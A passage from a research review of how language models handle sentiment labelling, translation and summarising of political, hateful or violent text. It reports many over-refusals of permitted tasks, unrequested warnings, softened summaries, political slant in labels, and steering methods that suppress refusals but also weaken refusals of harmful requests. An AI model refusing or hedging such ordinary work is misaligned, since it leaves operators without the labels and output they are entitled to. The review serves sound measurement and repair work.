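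When the experiment was repeated in Chinese with the four Chinese models, evasive answers, such as advice to use official channels, rose from 2% to 23% of replies. An operator who tests only in English, or counts only explicit refusals, could therefore underestimate how often these models fail to help.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found a similar pattern in ten models from six companies, five of them American. The Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, requested flyers and poems criticising political leaders. Osmonbekov reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests. The results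 for individual models are rough because each had only five attempts per leader, but they show that a model's country of origin is a poor predictor of its behaviour.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) helps to distinguish political censorship from general caution by comparing how often 19 models complied with requests involving benign claims and requests involving claims critical of China. For ten models, compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points on the China-critical requests. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the China-critical requests but only 70% of the benign ones, so its refusals reflect broad caution about politics rather than a special sensitivity about China.

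### From political questions to sentiment labels

Nearly all of these refusal rates come from requests to discuss politics or help with political activity, so they do not measure how often a sentiment pipeline would fail. Models seem to refuse far less often when they only process a political text. Naseh and colleagues translated the deleted Chinese articles into English, asked R1 to summarise or translate them, and found no sign of censorship. When Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify their political requests instead of fulfilling them, three refused none of 432 attempts and Doubao refused 62.

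The financial study mentioned earlier is closer still to ordinary business use, because its questions were about companies and any political content came from the supplied documents. Eight models from Chinese providers made 23,736 attempts to answer, and only 18 refusals, or 0.08%, remained in the final data. But the refusals were concentrated, with three DeepSeek models all refusing the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. An investor who monitors thousands of companies might never notice these refusals, but they could deprive an investor who follows Moutai of the same answers every time.

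## Experiments that set a harmless task on sensitive text

Several experiments give a model a harmless task, such as labelling or translation, with text likely to trigger its safety training, as a sentiment pipeline can do by accident. Most use violent or hateful text, which is a poor substitute for a political phrase, but they show how often a model refuses a task because of the accompanying text.

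### The task over-refusal benchmark

Maskey and colleagues built their benchmark to measure this. It contains 252 requests for sentiment classification, 276 for translation, 243 for rephrasing, 246 for decrypting a coded text and 30 for answering a question from a supplied passage.

The texts for the first three tasks came mostly from existing collections of prompts. Some are harmless, and others only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill a Python process" (stop a running program). The rest are harmful instructions, answers that comply with them, unsafe questions and jailbreak prompts. Of the 252 sentiment prompts, 84 contain safe text and 168 contain harmful text.

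GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, classified each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, which offers an alternative without doing the task. It then judged whether the reply was benign, cautious or harmful. A reply passed if it was a direct answer and either benign or cautious.

This standard is more lenient than a pipeline's because it accepts a label followed by a warning, which a strict parser might reject. Neither judgement depends on whether the label is correct, so a model that called every text "neutral" could get a perfect score.

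Llama 3.1 8B refused 36.4% of the sentiment tasks and 46.7% of the translations. Claude Sonnet 4 seldom refused a harmless task, and most of its refusals were of rephrasing requests and jailbreak prompts. GPT-4o refused 36.7% of the translations, often those into Hindi, Urdu or Nepali, which have relatively little training text. It refused few other harmless tasks. An old Qwen model refused 63.3% of the decryption tasks, which Llama hardly ever refused.

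These percentages come from few prompts. Maskey and colleagues held back 270 prompts for testing, and Llama wrongly refused 48 of them, 20 for sentiment and 28 for translation. Together with the percentages, these counts imply about 55 sentiment prompts and 60 translation prompts. These totals are uncertain because the paper also reports a translation refusal rate of 8.9% after its correction method, which is impossible with 60 prompts. With 20 refusals out of 55, chance alone means the true rate could be between about 25% and 50%.

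The sentiment rate may also include some refusals that the researchers consider correct. Their formula counts every refusal of a sentiment task as an error. It leaves out the exception for jailbreak prompts, although 46 of the 252 sentiment prompts contain jailbreak text.

The mix of texts matters more, because Llama's average refusal rate depends heavily on how many harmful texts the researchers included. Llama refused 83.3% of prompts containing harmful instructions and 60% of those containing harmful answers. Two-thirds of the sentiment texts were harmful, whereas a retailer's reviews would contain almost none. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a model refusing a review that calls a product "killer good", but the sentiment tasks used prompts written for chatbots, not customer reviews.

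### How the task changes the refusal rate

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) extended the tests of Llama 3.1 8B to twelve tasks and 3,725 prompts. The sentiment prompt asked for "positive", "negative" or "neutral", much like a template in a sentiment pipeline. Llama wrongly refused 13 of 47 sentiment prompts (27.7%), 18 of 49 translations into Hindi (36.7%) and 155 of 645 requests for keywords (24%).

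The sentiment refusal rate is probably lower because the researchers counted the same refusals differently, not because of an improvement. The follow-up excluded 7 sentiment refusals and 10 translation refusals that it classified as justified because the text was harmful. Including them brings the totals to 20 and 28, the same as in the first paper. A pipeline would lose all 20 sentiment labels whether or not the refusals were justified.

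On the new tasks, Llama refused only 3 of 186 requests to label each word's part of speech and 1 of 186 to put the words in random order. Both tasks require the model to write out the whole text, so repeating sensitive words doesn't seem to be enough to cause a refusal. Sentiment, translation and keyword extraction depend more on what the text means, which may make refusal more likely.

But Llama also answered all 30 questions about supplied passages, some of which were controversial, and that task depends on meaning too. The number of prompts per task ranged from 30 to 645, so the texts differed and the comparison is rough.

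### Hateful posts and political subjects

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with a task meant to reduce harm. Nine models had to remove the toxicity from hateful or offensive posts while keeping their meaning. The posts came from three English datasets with about 47,000 items in total.

Refusal rates ranged from 3.7% to 20.1% on the ParaDetox dataset and from 2.7% to 16.9% on the Davidson dataset, and they reached 32.5% on HateXplain. Mixtral had the highest rate on HateXplain but the lowest on ParaDetox, so a ranking of models on one kind of text may not hold for another. These rates include replies that rewrote the post but added moral commentary, so the rates of outright refusal were lower.

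HateXplain names many more nationalities, religions and other groups than the other two datasets, and Im and colleagues think this explains its higher rates. They also found that refused posts were usually more toxic than average for their dataset. Swearing seemed to matter less, since only about a fifth of the refused HateXplain posts contained a swear word.

Individual words can still have a large effect. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, a study of interviews with survivors of firearm violence, explicit language almost guaranteed a refusal, especially a racial slur that the speakers had used without hostility. These refusals occurred even though the prompts said the request came from researchers.

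Im and colleagues measured which subjects models refused most by dividing each subject's share of the refused posts by its share of the whole dataset. A ratio above 1 means that models refused posts on that subject more often than posts overall. The ratio averaged 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex. At a ratio of 1.36, a model that refused 10% of all posts would refuse about 13.6% of the political ones. The ratio for political ideology was also above 1 in French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean posts.

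This is some of the better evidence that a political subject makes models more likely to refuse a harmless task. But posts about political ideology may also have been more toxic, and the ratio doesn't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of toxicity. Every post in the study was also offensive, so the result may not apply to a polite review that mentions a banned party.

### Refusals, warnings and softened text

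For the Swiss court study described earlier, Wuhrmann and colleagues searched more than 15,000 criminal rulings for long passages containing obscene, sexual or violent words and found 648. They had three models compare the passages in pairs to rank them by severity, then kept the 100 most severe. Of these, 89 concerned sexual content or minors and 11 physical violence.

Wuhrmann and colleagues translated the passages so that each was available in German, French, Italian and English, then wrote 5,200 prompts asking for a translation or a summary. They chose passages for severity, without regard to past refusals, so the selection didn't guarantee high refusal rates as it did for R1 in *R1dacted*. The passages are still unusually difficult, and they warn against treating the results as failure rates for routine court work.

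| Model | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Summaries with a warning | Translations with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

An operator who counted only refusals would consider Apertus and Gemma almost as dependable as Qwen, but those two models also add warnings. GPT-OSS refuses fairly often but never adds a warning.

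A model can also complete the task but omit or soften the unpleasant details. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to measure this but gave up because there was too little agreement between their three judge models about which replies were softened. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.05 for translations and 0.40 for summaries. Deliberate softening is difficult to recognise in a summary, which has to leave things out. The researchers also read some of Llama's summaries themselves and found that some omitted crucial details of the offence.

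The equivalent failure in sentiment classification would be labelling a clearly positive or negative text "neutral". *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) found many such labels when models classified Bengali social-media posts from fixed lists of options. Human annotators had labelled 184 posts positive or negative. On average, the models gave about 85 of them (46.1%) a fallback label instead. They did the same with 79.9% of the posts that annotators had marked hateful.

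The study doesn't show that safety training caused these errors, and the models may just be worse at understanding implied meaning in Bengali. Still, the size of the loss is a reason to check the models' labels as well as their refusals.

### Language

The court study gives the cleanest evidence on language because it used the same passages throughout. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of those into German. Writing the instruction in the language of the sensitive passage, rather than the language of the requested translation, multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS.

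An operator who labels reviews in several languages has to write the template either in English or in each review's language. The court results suggest that matching the review's language could increase refusals. However, the researchers compared instruction languages only for translations and for summaries written in another language, so the effect on a one-word label is uncertain.

Im and colleagues found even larger differences with hateful posts. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of the Chinese ones. The posts came from different datasets, so language was not the only difference. In a better-controlled test, they translated HateXplain's English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translated the results back. Refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. The translation may have softened some of the posts, which would also have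 reduced refusals.

Im and colleagues suspect that models refuse less in Chinese because their safety training is mostly in English and they fail to recognise Chinese insults. Neither reason would apply to political phrases that a Chinese developer has covered in its model's Chinese training. In the study of requests for help with political activity, Chinese models gave more evasive answers in Chinese than in English. Translating reviews into Chinese could therefore reduce refusals caused by hate speech but increase those caused by politics.

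### How far the results apply to political phrases

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat neutral text on political and social subjects. The text consisted of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, including 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese internet. The researchers tested DeepSeek in both English and Chinese.

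Average refusal rates varied by model from 1.2% to 3.9%. DeepSeek refused pages on the Chinese topics at high rates, but OpenAI's models did not. Some of DeepSeek's refusals were blocks by its API, which often returned a 400 error with the message "Content Exists Risk". GPT-5 also returned 400 errors, with a message about limiting access for safety reasons, although OpenAI's API documentation did not mention this error.

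Politics did not cause all of these refusals. In the first run, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals gave the length of the text as the reason. A sentiment pipeline might also have fewer failures, because the model has to return only one word instead of repeating a long page. However, Dai and colleagues left out replies that neither repeated the page nor openly refused.

GPT-4.1 began refusing many more pages about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing pages about abortion medication in early September. A news pipeline could lose labels on a subject just as that subject becomes prominent, even if the operator hasn't changed anything.

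These low averages are probably a better guide to how models handle political phrases than Llama's 36.4% on sentiment tasks. Developers train models specifically to refuse harmful instructions and hate speech, but only some developers restrict mentions of a protest or a banned party. Harmful material also made up most or all of each text in Maskey and colleagues' benchmark, whereas a political phrase may be a small part of a review of a kettle.

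Many of the benchmark's texts are also commands, which a model can mistake for the user's request, as Llama apparently did with the phrase about hiring disabled people. Llama refused less often when the text was a harmful answer than when it was a harmful instruction, which is consistent with this explanation, though the two kinds of text differ in other ways. A customer's mention of the anniversary of a protest contains no command that the model could misread.

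Still, a model trained to avoid a particular political subject could fail to separate that subject from the task, just as Llama failed with violent text. The repeated refusals of questions about Kweichow Moutai may be an example. Operators can therefore expect few failures on political text in general, but possibly many on subjects their provider restricts.

Newer models may behave differently from those in the sentiment tests. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published refusal rates for current frontier models on sentiment or stance labelling. Wuhrmann and colleagues note that current models have largely stopped refusing the safe but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, one of the collections behind the over-refusal benchmark. Their results for Gemma 4 suggest that warnings can remain common after refusals nearly disappear.

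## Evidence from inside the model on why it refuses the task

Refusal rates measure how often a model refuses a task, but not why. Researchers can also examine the numbers an open-weight model computes while producing a reply. The most relevant work of this kind uses Llama 3.1 8B, which refused over a third of the benchmark's sentiment tasks. This work suggests that the model's refusal to label a violent text differs internally from its refusal of a harmful request. The evidence is fairly good for Llama and weaker for other models.

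### Hidden states, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a *hidden state*, and passes it to the next layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. Researchers often study the hidden state of the prompt's last token because the model uses it to predict the first token of the reply.

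A hidden state is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Researchers measure how refused prompts differ from answered ones by averaging the hidden states of each group at a given layer and subtracting one average from the other. The result is a *direction*, an arrow from one group's average to the other's.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The silhouette score measures how well groups of points separate, by comparing each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap.

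### Two kinds of refusal in Llama

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled models' refusals of harmful requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 3.1 8B and looked for a similar direction behind over-refusals. They calculated one direction pointing from answered prompts to refused harmful requests, and another pointing from answered prompts to harmless tasks that the model refused, such as labelling the sentiment of a question about killing someone.

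Refusals of harmful requests were very similar across tasks. When the researchers calculated a separate direction for each task, a single direction captured 79.7% of the resulting set. For over-refusals, the best single direction captured only 46.9%, so a refused sentiment task came with a different shift than a refused translation.

In the middle layers, the hidden states clustered mainly by task, and the five tasks were most distinct at layer 12, with a silhouette score of 0.45. Refused and answered prompts within a task were much harder to separate, with a score of at most 0.17. Refused sentiment prompts therefore lay among the answered sentiment prompts, not with the refused harmful requests. At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction, which indicates partial overlap.

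Llama's hidden states indicated the task even when it refused. This is some evidence against the simplest explanation of task over-refusal, that the model misses the instruction and responds only to the alarming text. But all the prompts for a task shared the same template, so the clusters of hidden states may partly reflect the template's wording. A model can also encode the task without using that information properly when it replies.

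*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that hidden states at the end of an instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the formatting tokens after it clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings did not always correlate strongly, so a model could, in principle, represent a review as unpleasant and still label it.

Maskey and colleagues also looked for a single component responsible for over-refusals. They tested attention heads, which move information between tokens, by taking one head's output from a prompt that Llama had answered and substituting it into one that Llama had refused. Even the most influential heads reversed only 3 of 49 refusals. Over-refusal probably depends on many components acting together, which would make it hard to fix by changing just one.

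### How firm the distinction is

The original comparison of over-refusals uses 20 refused sentiment prompts and 28 refused transl
prompts, because Llama did not over-refuse the other tasks. Averages from so few points in 4,096 dimensions are noisy, and noise tends to make two directions look less alike than they are, so the true cosine could be higher than 0.41. A later comparison between models, in the paper's appendix, gives 0.67 for Llama and 0.90 for Google's Gemma 3.

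The same comparison tested how well a single direction captured each kind of refusal.

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |

The gap has the same sign in all three models but is large only in Llama. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge this and say the over-refusal result is established only for Llama. The clustering by task generalized better, with peak silhouette scores of 0.551 in Qwen and 0.445 in Gemma.

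Different directions do not necessarily mean different mechanisms, either. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, requests with missing information and over-refusals of safe questions, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2, cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, so 0.41 is an ordinary value for two kinds of refusal.

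When Joad and colleagues pushed the models' hidden states along any of these directions, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together in much the same way. The choice of direction mostly changed how the models worded their refusals. They attribute this to a core set of internal features shared by all kinds of refusal, along with other features specific to each kind. Over-refusals in sentiment tasks may likewise involve both a common refusal mechanism and something specific to the task.

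*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) supports the first half of the Llama finding. One direction was enough to control safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model, but even five did not reliably control refusals when the prompt told the model to decline everything, including a question about nuclear fission. This shows that refusals can differ internally depending on context, although the comparison was with instructed refusals, which are not the same as over-refusals.

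Results from probes need even more caution. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something about a prompt from the model's hidden states. In Llama, a probe identified the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by layer 6. Another probe separated over-refusals from refusals of harmful prompts almost perfectly from the start. Maskey and colleagues warn that this second probe may have learned surface wording, because the two groups of prompts came from different datasets.

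*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that probes separated politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones with 100% accuracy in all nine models tested. This result is weak evidence that the models represent political sensitivity, because the probes separated food from technology just as well. They also scored 100% when the researcher shuffled the labels at random, since 48 prompts are easy to divide in a space with thousands of dimensions. A better test is to train the probe on some political subjects and try it on another. The best layers then scored between 93.8% and 100%, while probes with shuffled labels did no better than chance on prompts they had not seen. The models seem to represent political sensitivity in general, but this doesn't explain whether they will refuse.

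### SafeConstellations

Suppressing refusal in general is a poor fix because it also removes proper refusals of harmful requests. In *SafeConstellations*, Maskey and colleagues tried a narrower method that shifts a model's hidden states only on tasks the operator has listed as harmless. Their list included every task in the benchmark except rephrasing, which someone could use to produce harmful text.

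Before using the method, the researchers ran the model on example prompts for each task and sorted the replies into acceptable answers and refusals. They averaged each group's hidden states at every layer to get an answered centre and a refused centre, then kept the five layers where the two groups separated best. For sentiment in Llama, these were layers 11, 14, 15, 16 and the final layer.

When a new prompt arrives, the software compares its hidden states with the stored centres and picks the task that fits best. If its confidence in the match is below 0.85, or the task isn't on the list, the model replies as usual. Otherwise the software selects up to four layers where the prompt is relatively close to the refused centre and far from the answered one. At each of those layers, it makes this change:

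*h*′ = *h* + λ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the prompt's hidden state at that layer and *h*′ is the hidden state after the shift. *v* is the task's answered centre minus its refused centre, so it points from refusal towards an answer. Dividing *v* by its length, ‖*v*‖, scales it to length 1, so λ alone sets the size of the shift.

λ is the product of four numbers: a base strength of 0.3, the confidence that the software has identified the task, a multiplier for the layer's depth (0.8 for early layers, 1.0 for middle ones and 1.2 for late ones), and 1 minus an alignment score. The alignment score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the prompt gets closer to the answered centre than to the refused one. A prompt equally close to both scores 0.5. With a confidence of 0.9 at a middle layer, the shift would have a size of 0.3 × 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.5, or 0.135.

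The published formula for recognising the task is puzzling. It subtracts the prompt's cosine similarity to the refused centre from its similarity to the answered centre, so the highest scores go to prompts that already look likely to get an answer and least need the repair. If the two centres are close together, the difference should seldom reach 0.85, yet the paper reports that its best version shifted 85.4% of samples. The software presumably calculates confidence differently, so anyone reproducing the method would need to check the published code.

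This matters less for a sentiment pipeline, because its operator already knows the task and could skip the recognition step. But the operator cannot tell from the template whether a review contains a jailbreak prompt that the model should refuse.

### What the repair achieved

Maskey and colleagues tested the method on the benchmark's 270 test prompts. The first row for each model covers all tasks together.

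| Model and task | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after | Stated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all tasks | 17.77% | 4.81% | 72.92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment | 36.4% | 18.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 46.7% | 8.9% | 81.0% |
| Qwen1.5 7B, all tasks | 8.15% | 2.96% | 63.64% |
| Qwen1.5 7B, decryption | 63.33% | 43.33% | 29.41% |

Overall, Llama's refusals fell from 48 to 13. Sentiment classification improved less than translation, and Llama still refused nearly one sentiment prompt in five.

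The decryption row contains an error, since a fall from 63.33% to 43.33% is a reduction of 31.6%, not 29.41%. It also conflicts with Qwen's overall result. A rate of 43.33% requires at least 13 refusals, but 2.96% of 270 prompts is 8, so the two rows cannot describe the same run on the same prompts.

The researchers may have built the centres from the test prompts, which would make the results look better than they should. The appendix lists 20 refused sentiment prompts and 28 refused translations as the examples behind Llama's stored layers. These total 48, exactly the number of refusals in the test set. The paper describes a training set three times the size of the test set, which should have produced many more refusals. This may only be a reporting error.

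The method left accuracy unchanged on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama scored 46.57% and Qwen scored 28.42%, with or without it. These results offer limited reassurance because exam questions are not on the list of harmless tasks, so the software should rarely have shifted anything during the test. Qwen's score is also close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

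The evaluation did not measure whether the recovered sentiment labels are correct, which would be a more useful check for a pipeline. In one published example, Llama refused to label the phrase about discouraging the hiring of disabled people. After the shift, it labeled the sentiment negative and added that the text promoted discrimination. The label is reasonable, but the added comment could cause a parse failure.

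The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Shifting only the final layer left 16 refusals instead of 13, and using a fixed set of late layers left 17. These differences are too small to show that selecting layers for each prompt is worthwhile. Task-specific directions seem more important. Without them, a strong shift left 19 refusals but reduced the MMLU score to 43.66%, and some replies became garbled or repeated words endlessly.

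A similar method has worked on sensitive text in retrieved documents. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that over-refusals by Llama 3.1 8B fell from 53.4% to 4.3% on 495 test samples.

### Practical limits

The tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and refusals may work differently inside larger ones. The method requires access to a model's weights and hidden states, which rules out closed models such as GPT and Claude, and it does not affect external filters.

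The stored centres are static and specific to one model, so an operator who changes models has to rebuild them. They may also become less accurate if the kind of text changes. Maskey and colleagues say that four to eight examples each of answers and refusals were enough to add a task. The store for five tasks takes up about 847 MB.

Speed may matter more, because the method adds about 0.2 seconds to each short reply and cannot process prompts in batches. For 100,000 reviews, the extra calculation alone would take about five and a half hours, and running the prompts one at a time could add considerably more.

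The method also removes some proper refusals. When Maskey and colleagues tested it again for the 2026 study, over-refusals fell from 55% to zero, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 65% to 30%. These figures come from a single run, but they are a reason not to assume that limiting the repair to harmless tasks makes it safe. The risk is smaller in a pipeline that returns only one of three labels than in a chatbot using the same model.

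### Political refusals inside the model

The Llama studies used mostly violent or otherwise harmful text. Political refusals may arise differently inside the model. If so, centres built from violent text would be of little use for reviews that mention a banned party.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* compared the direction for subjects sensitive in China with the direction for harmful requests. The two were almost at right angles in models from three developers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05. In a fourth developer's model, they nearly coincided in the early layers, with a similarity of 0.93. A repair for one kind of refusal might therefore also work on the other in some models, but not in most.

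*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained a tool to break the models' hidden states into features, some shared and some exclusive to one model. One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled its alignment with the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it gave a propaganda-like answer when the researchers strengthened the feature and a more truthful one when they reversed it. The corresponding change had almost no effect on Llama.

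The researchers found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3, so the finding is only partly independent confirmation. Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that Llama may well represent the same concept in another form. Still, the feature suggests that some political refusals depend on something Llama lacks, and that results from Llama may not apply to those refusals.

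Political refusals can also be limited to very few subjects. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) used 120 prompts in 15 political categories and recorded 9 refusals. Eight were on Tiananmen, the only category that always produced a refusal. The automated count missed some refusals, so the overall rate of 7.5% is probably too low. An operator trying to build a refused centre for political reviews might find enough examples on only one subject, and the repair might not work on others.

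All of this evidence on political subjects comes from prompts directly about those subjects, not from sentiment tasks. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested would mostly classify political requests that they would not fulfil, so a model can represent a subject as sensitive and still complete a classification task.

Some models may no longer refuse political requests. In one model family examined in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while answers shifted towards the Chinese government's account of events. Moving hidden states away from a refused centre cannot correct slanted answers.

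Removing the political direction can introduce new errors. In the same study, three of four models gave accurate answers after the removal, but the fourth made up facts in 72% of its answers, for example by describing the wrong historical event. A similar failure in a sentiment pipeline would replace a missing label with a wrong one.

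## Experiments that change one political name or phrase

A wrong label is hard to notice without a correct one for comparison. Some experiments avoid this problem by changing only a political name or phrase in a text and comparing the labels before and after. If the label changes by more than the model's usual random variation, the edit caused it. These experiments are the closest to an insertion test, but most change the names of politicians, countries or armed groups rather than phrases that a provider restricts, and several use a task other than sentiment classification.

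### Swapping politicians' names

The largest of these experiments uses a sentiment task. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from European news reports. Seven models then labelled the sentiment towards the named politician, which can differ from the sentiment of the whole sentence. For example, the label for "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" should be the same whoever X is.

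The researchers ran the test in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and collected nearly 25 million labels. They used two sizes each of Qwen and Llama 3, along with Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 32B and GPT-4o mini, all of which are now old. They set the models to return their most probable answer, so randomness should explain little of the variation.

For each sentence, they calculated the entropy of the labels:

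*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + *p*₃ log *p*₃)

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares of names that received a negative, neutral and positive label. With base-2 logarithms, entropy ranges from 0, if every name gets the same label, to 1.58, if the names split equally among the three labels. A sentence that a model labels negative for 90% of names and neutral for the other 10% has an entropy of 0.47. A model's inconsistency in a language is its average entropy over all 450 sentences.

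All 42 combinations of model and language showed some inconsistency. Entropy doesn't indicate which names get better labels, so Elbouanani and colleagues also compared average sentiment by political alignment. Models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative ones to those of the right and far right. This pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in the other three languages. It was also stronger in the larger versions of Qwen and Llama, so using a larger model doesn't necessarily reduce it.

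Some individual names had large effects. The labels for Donald Trump averaged −0.23, apparently on a scale from −1 to +1, and those for Marine Le Pen −0.28, while those for New Zealand's former prime minister Jacinda Ardern averaged +0.12. The sentences were evenly split between positive, neutral and negative, so an average of −0.23 is equivalent to lowering about 23 in every 100 labels by one step. The labels for Adolf Hitler averaged −0.81, so the models labelled him negatively in most sentences, including many that praised him.

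GPT-4 generated a fictional control name for each politician, matching the person's gender, birth year and country. With these names, inconsistency fell and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. The most extreme averages for fictional names were about −0.06 and +0.04. Women's names still scored a little higher than men's, and Russian names a little lower than others.

This is good evidence that most of the variation came from what the models had learned about real people. It is weaker evidence about politics, because fictional people lack fame and criminal histories as well as political ones. Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge known for his work against organised crime, had one of the highest averages.

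The prompt may also have caused some of the slant. It contained nine labelled examples, and one of the three negative ones was about Le Pen. The published significance test results for GPT-4o mini are identical to four decimal places in English and Chinese, so one set is presumably a copy of the other.

The models weren't very accurate even with the original names. When the researchers tested the prompt on those, four of the models had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) between 0.59 and 0.73 in English. Journalists often express opinions of politicians indirectly, and a name probably has more influence when the rest of the sentence leaves the sentiment unclear. The classification of a direct complaint, such as one about a broken kettle lid, should be harder to change.

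The experiment also doesn't measure how often a name causes a refusal or a parse failure. The researchers chose their prompt partly because it produced few invalid answers, and they dropped several other models that were inaccurate or gave unusable replies.

### Swapping the sides in a war

Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík (2025), in *BIPOLAR*, generated pairs of statements about the war between Russia and Ukraine that swapped the two countries, such as a call for peace by Russia and the same call by Ukraine. The statements covered 15 kinds of event, each in a positive and a negative version. Five models scored the sentiment of each statement from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive), and the researchers defined bias as the average score for Ukraine minus the average score for Russia.

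All five models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro) scored Ukraine higher than Russia on average, for both positive and negative events. Llama 3 8B had the smallest gap. There were exceptions, including positive statements about fighting, where all five models favoured Russia.

The direction of the bias is more reliable than its size. The paper reports a total for each model, described as the sum of the absolute gaps over the 15 kinds of event. For Mistral's negative statements, the total is 1,490. That would be an average gap of about 99 points on a 100-point scale, which is hardly possible, so the totals must measure something else. Mistral is also the most biased model by these totals, but the paper's text describes Gemini as the most biased in almost every category.

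The gaps may not all be errors, either. Filip and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ones, and a reader who has followed the war may react differently to an attack by Russia than to an attack by Ukraine. Human scores wouldn't entirely settle the matter, because people are not neutral judges. A 2018 experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer found that the party's name influenced how people coded political statements. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), which repeats that experiment with language models, argues that the models will use party names in the same way. An operator who wants human labels for comparison might therefore have to hide the names from the people doing the labeling.

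Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini also tended to give more moderate scores to negative statements about Ukraine and positive statements about Russia. Filip and colleagues suggest that safety training may be responsible. Rogers and Zhang suspected something similar about the "neutral" labels on Weibo posts, but neither study tested the idea. If a pipeline converted these scores into positive, neutral and negative labels, some of the more moderate scores would probably become "neutral".

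In one variation, which resembles adding a sensitive phrase, the researchers placed a paragraph of background on the war before the instruction. Sentiment scores fell for almost every model and type of statement. The researchers call the paragraph neutral, but it mentions dehumanisation, extremism and the oppression of minorities, so its negative wording could have lowered the scores even if the models were not especially sensitive to the war. In another variation, they told the models to answer as a citizen of Russia or Ukraine, which generally changed the scores more than translating the statements did.

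When a model returned a malformed reply, the researchers repeated the query several times and excluded any reply that was still malformed. This is reasonable for a study of bias, but it removes the failures that would leave texts unlabeled in a pipeline.

### Adding loaded phrases to conflict reports

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, had models sort reports of political violence into six types, including battles, protests and violence against civilians. The reports came from ACLED, a project that records armed conflicts, and covered 1,000 events each in Nigeria and Cameroon. The researchers inserted phrases that cast one party as illegitimate, or replaced one party with another, such as "Police" with "Unidentified Armed Group". They used only events whose correct type was fairly clear.

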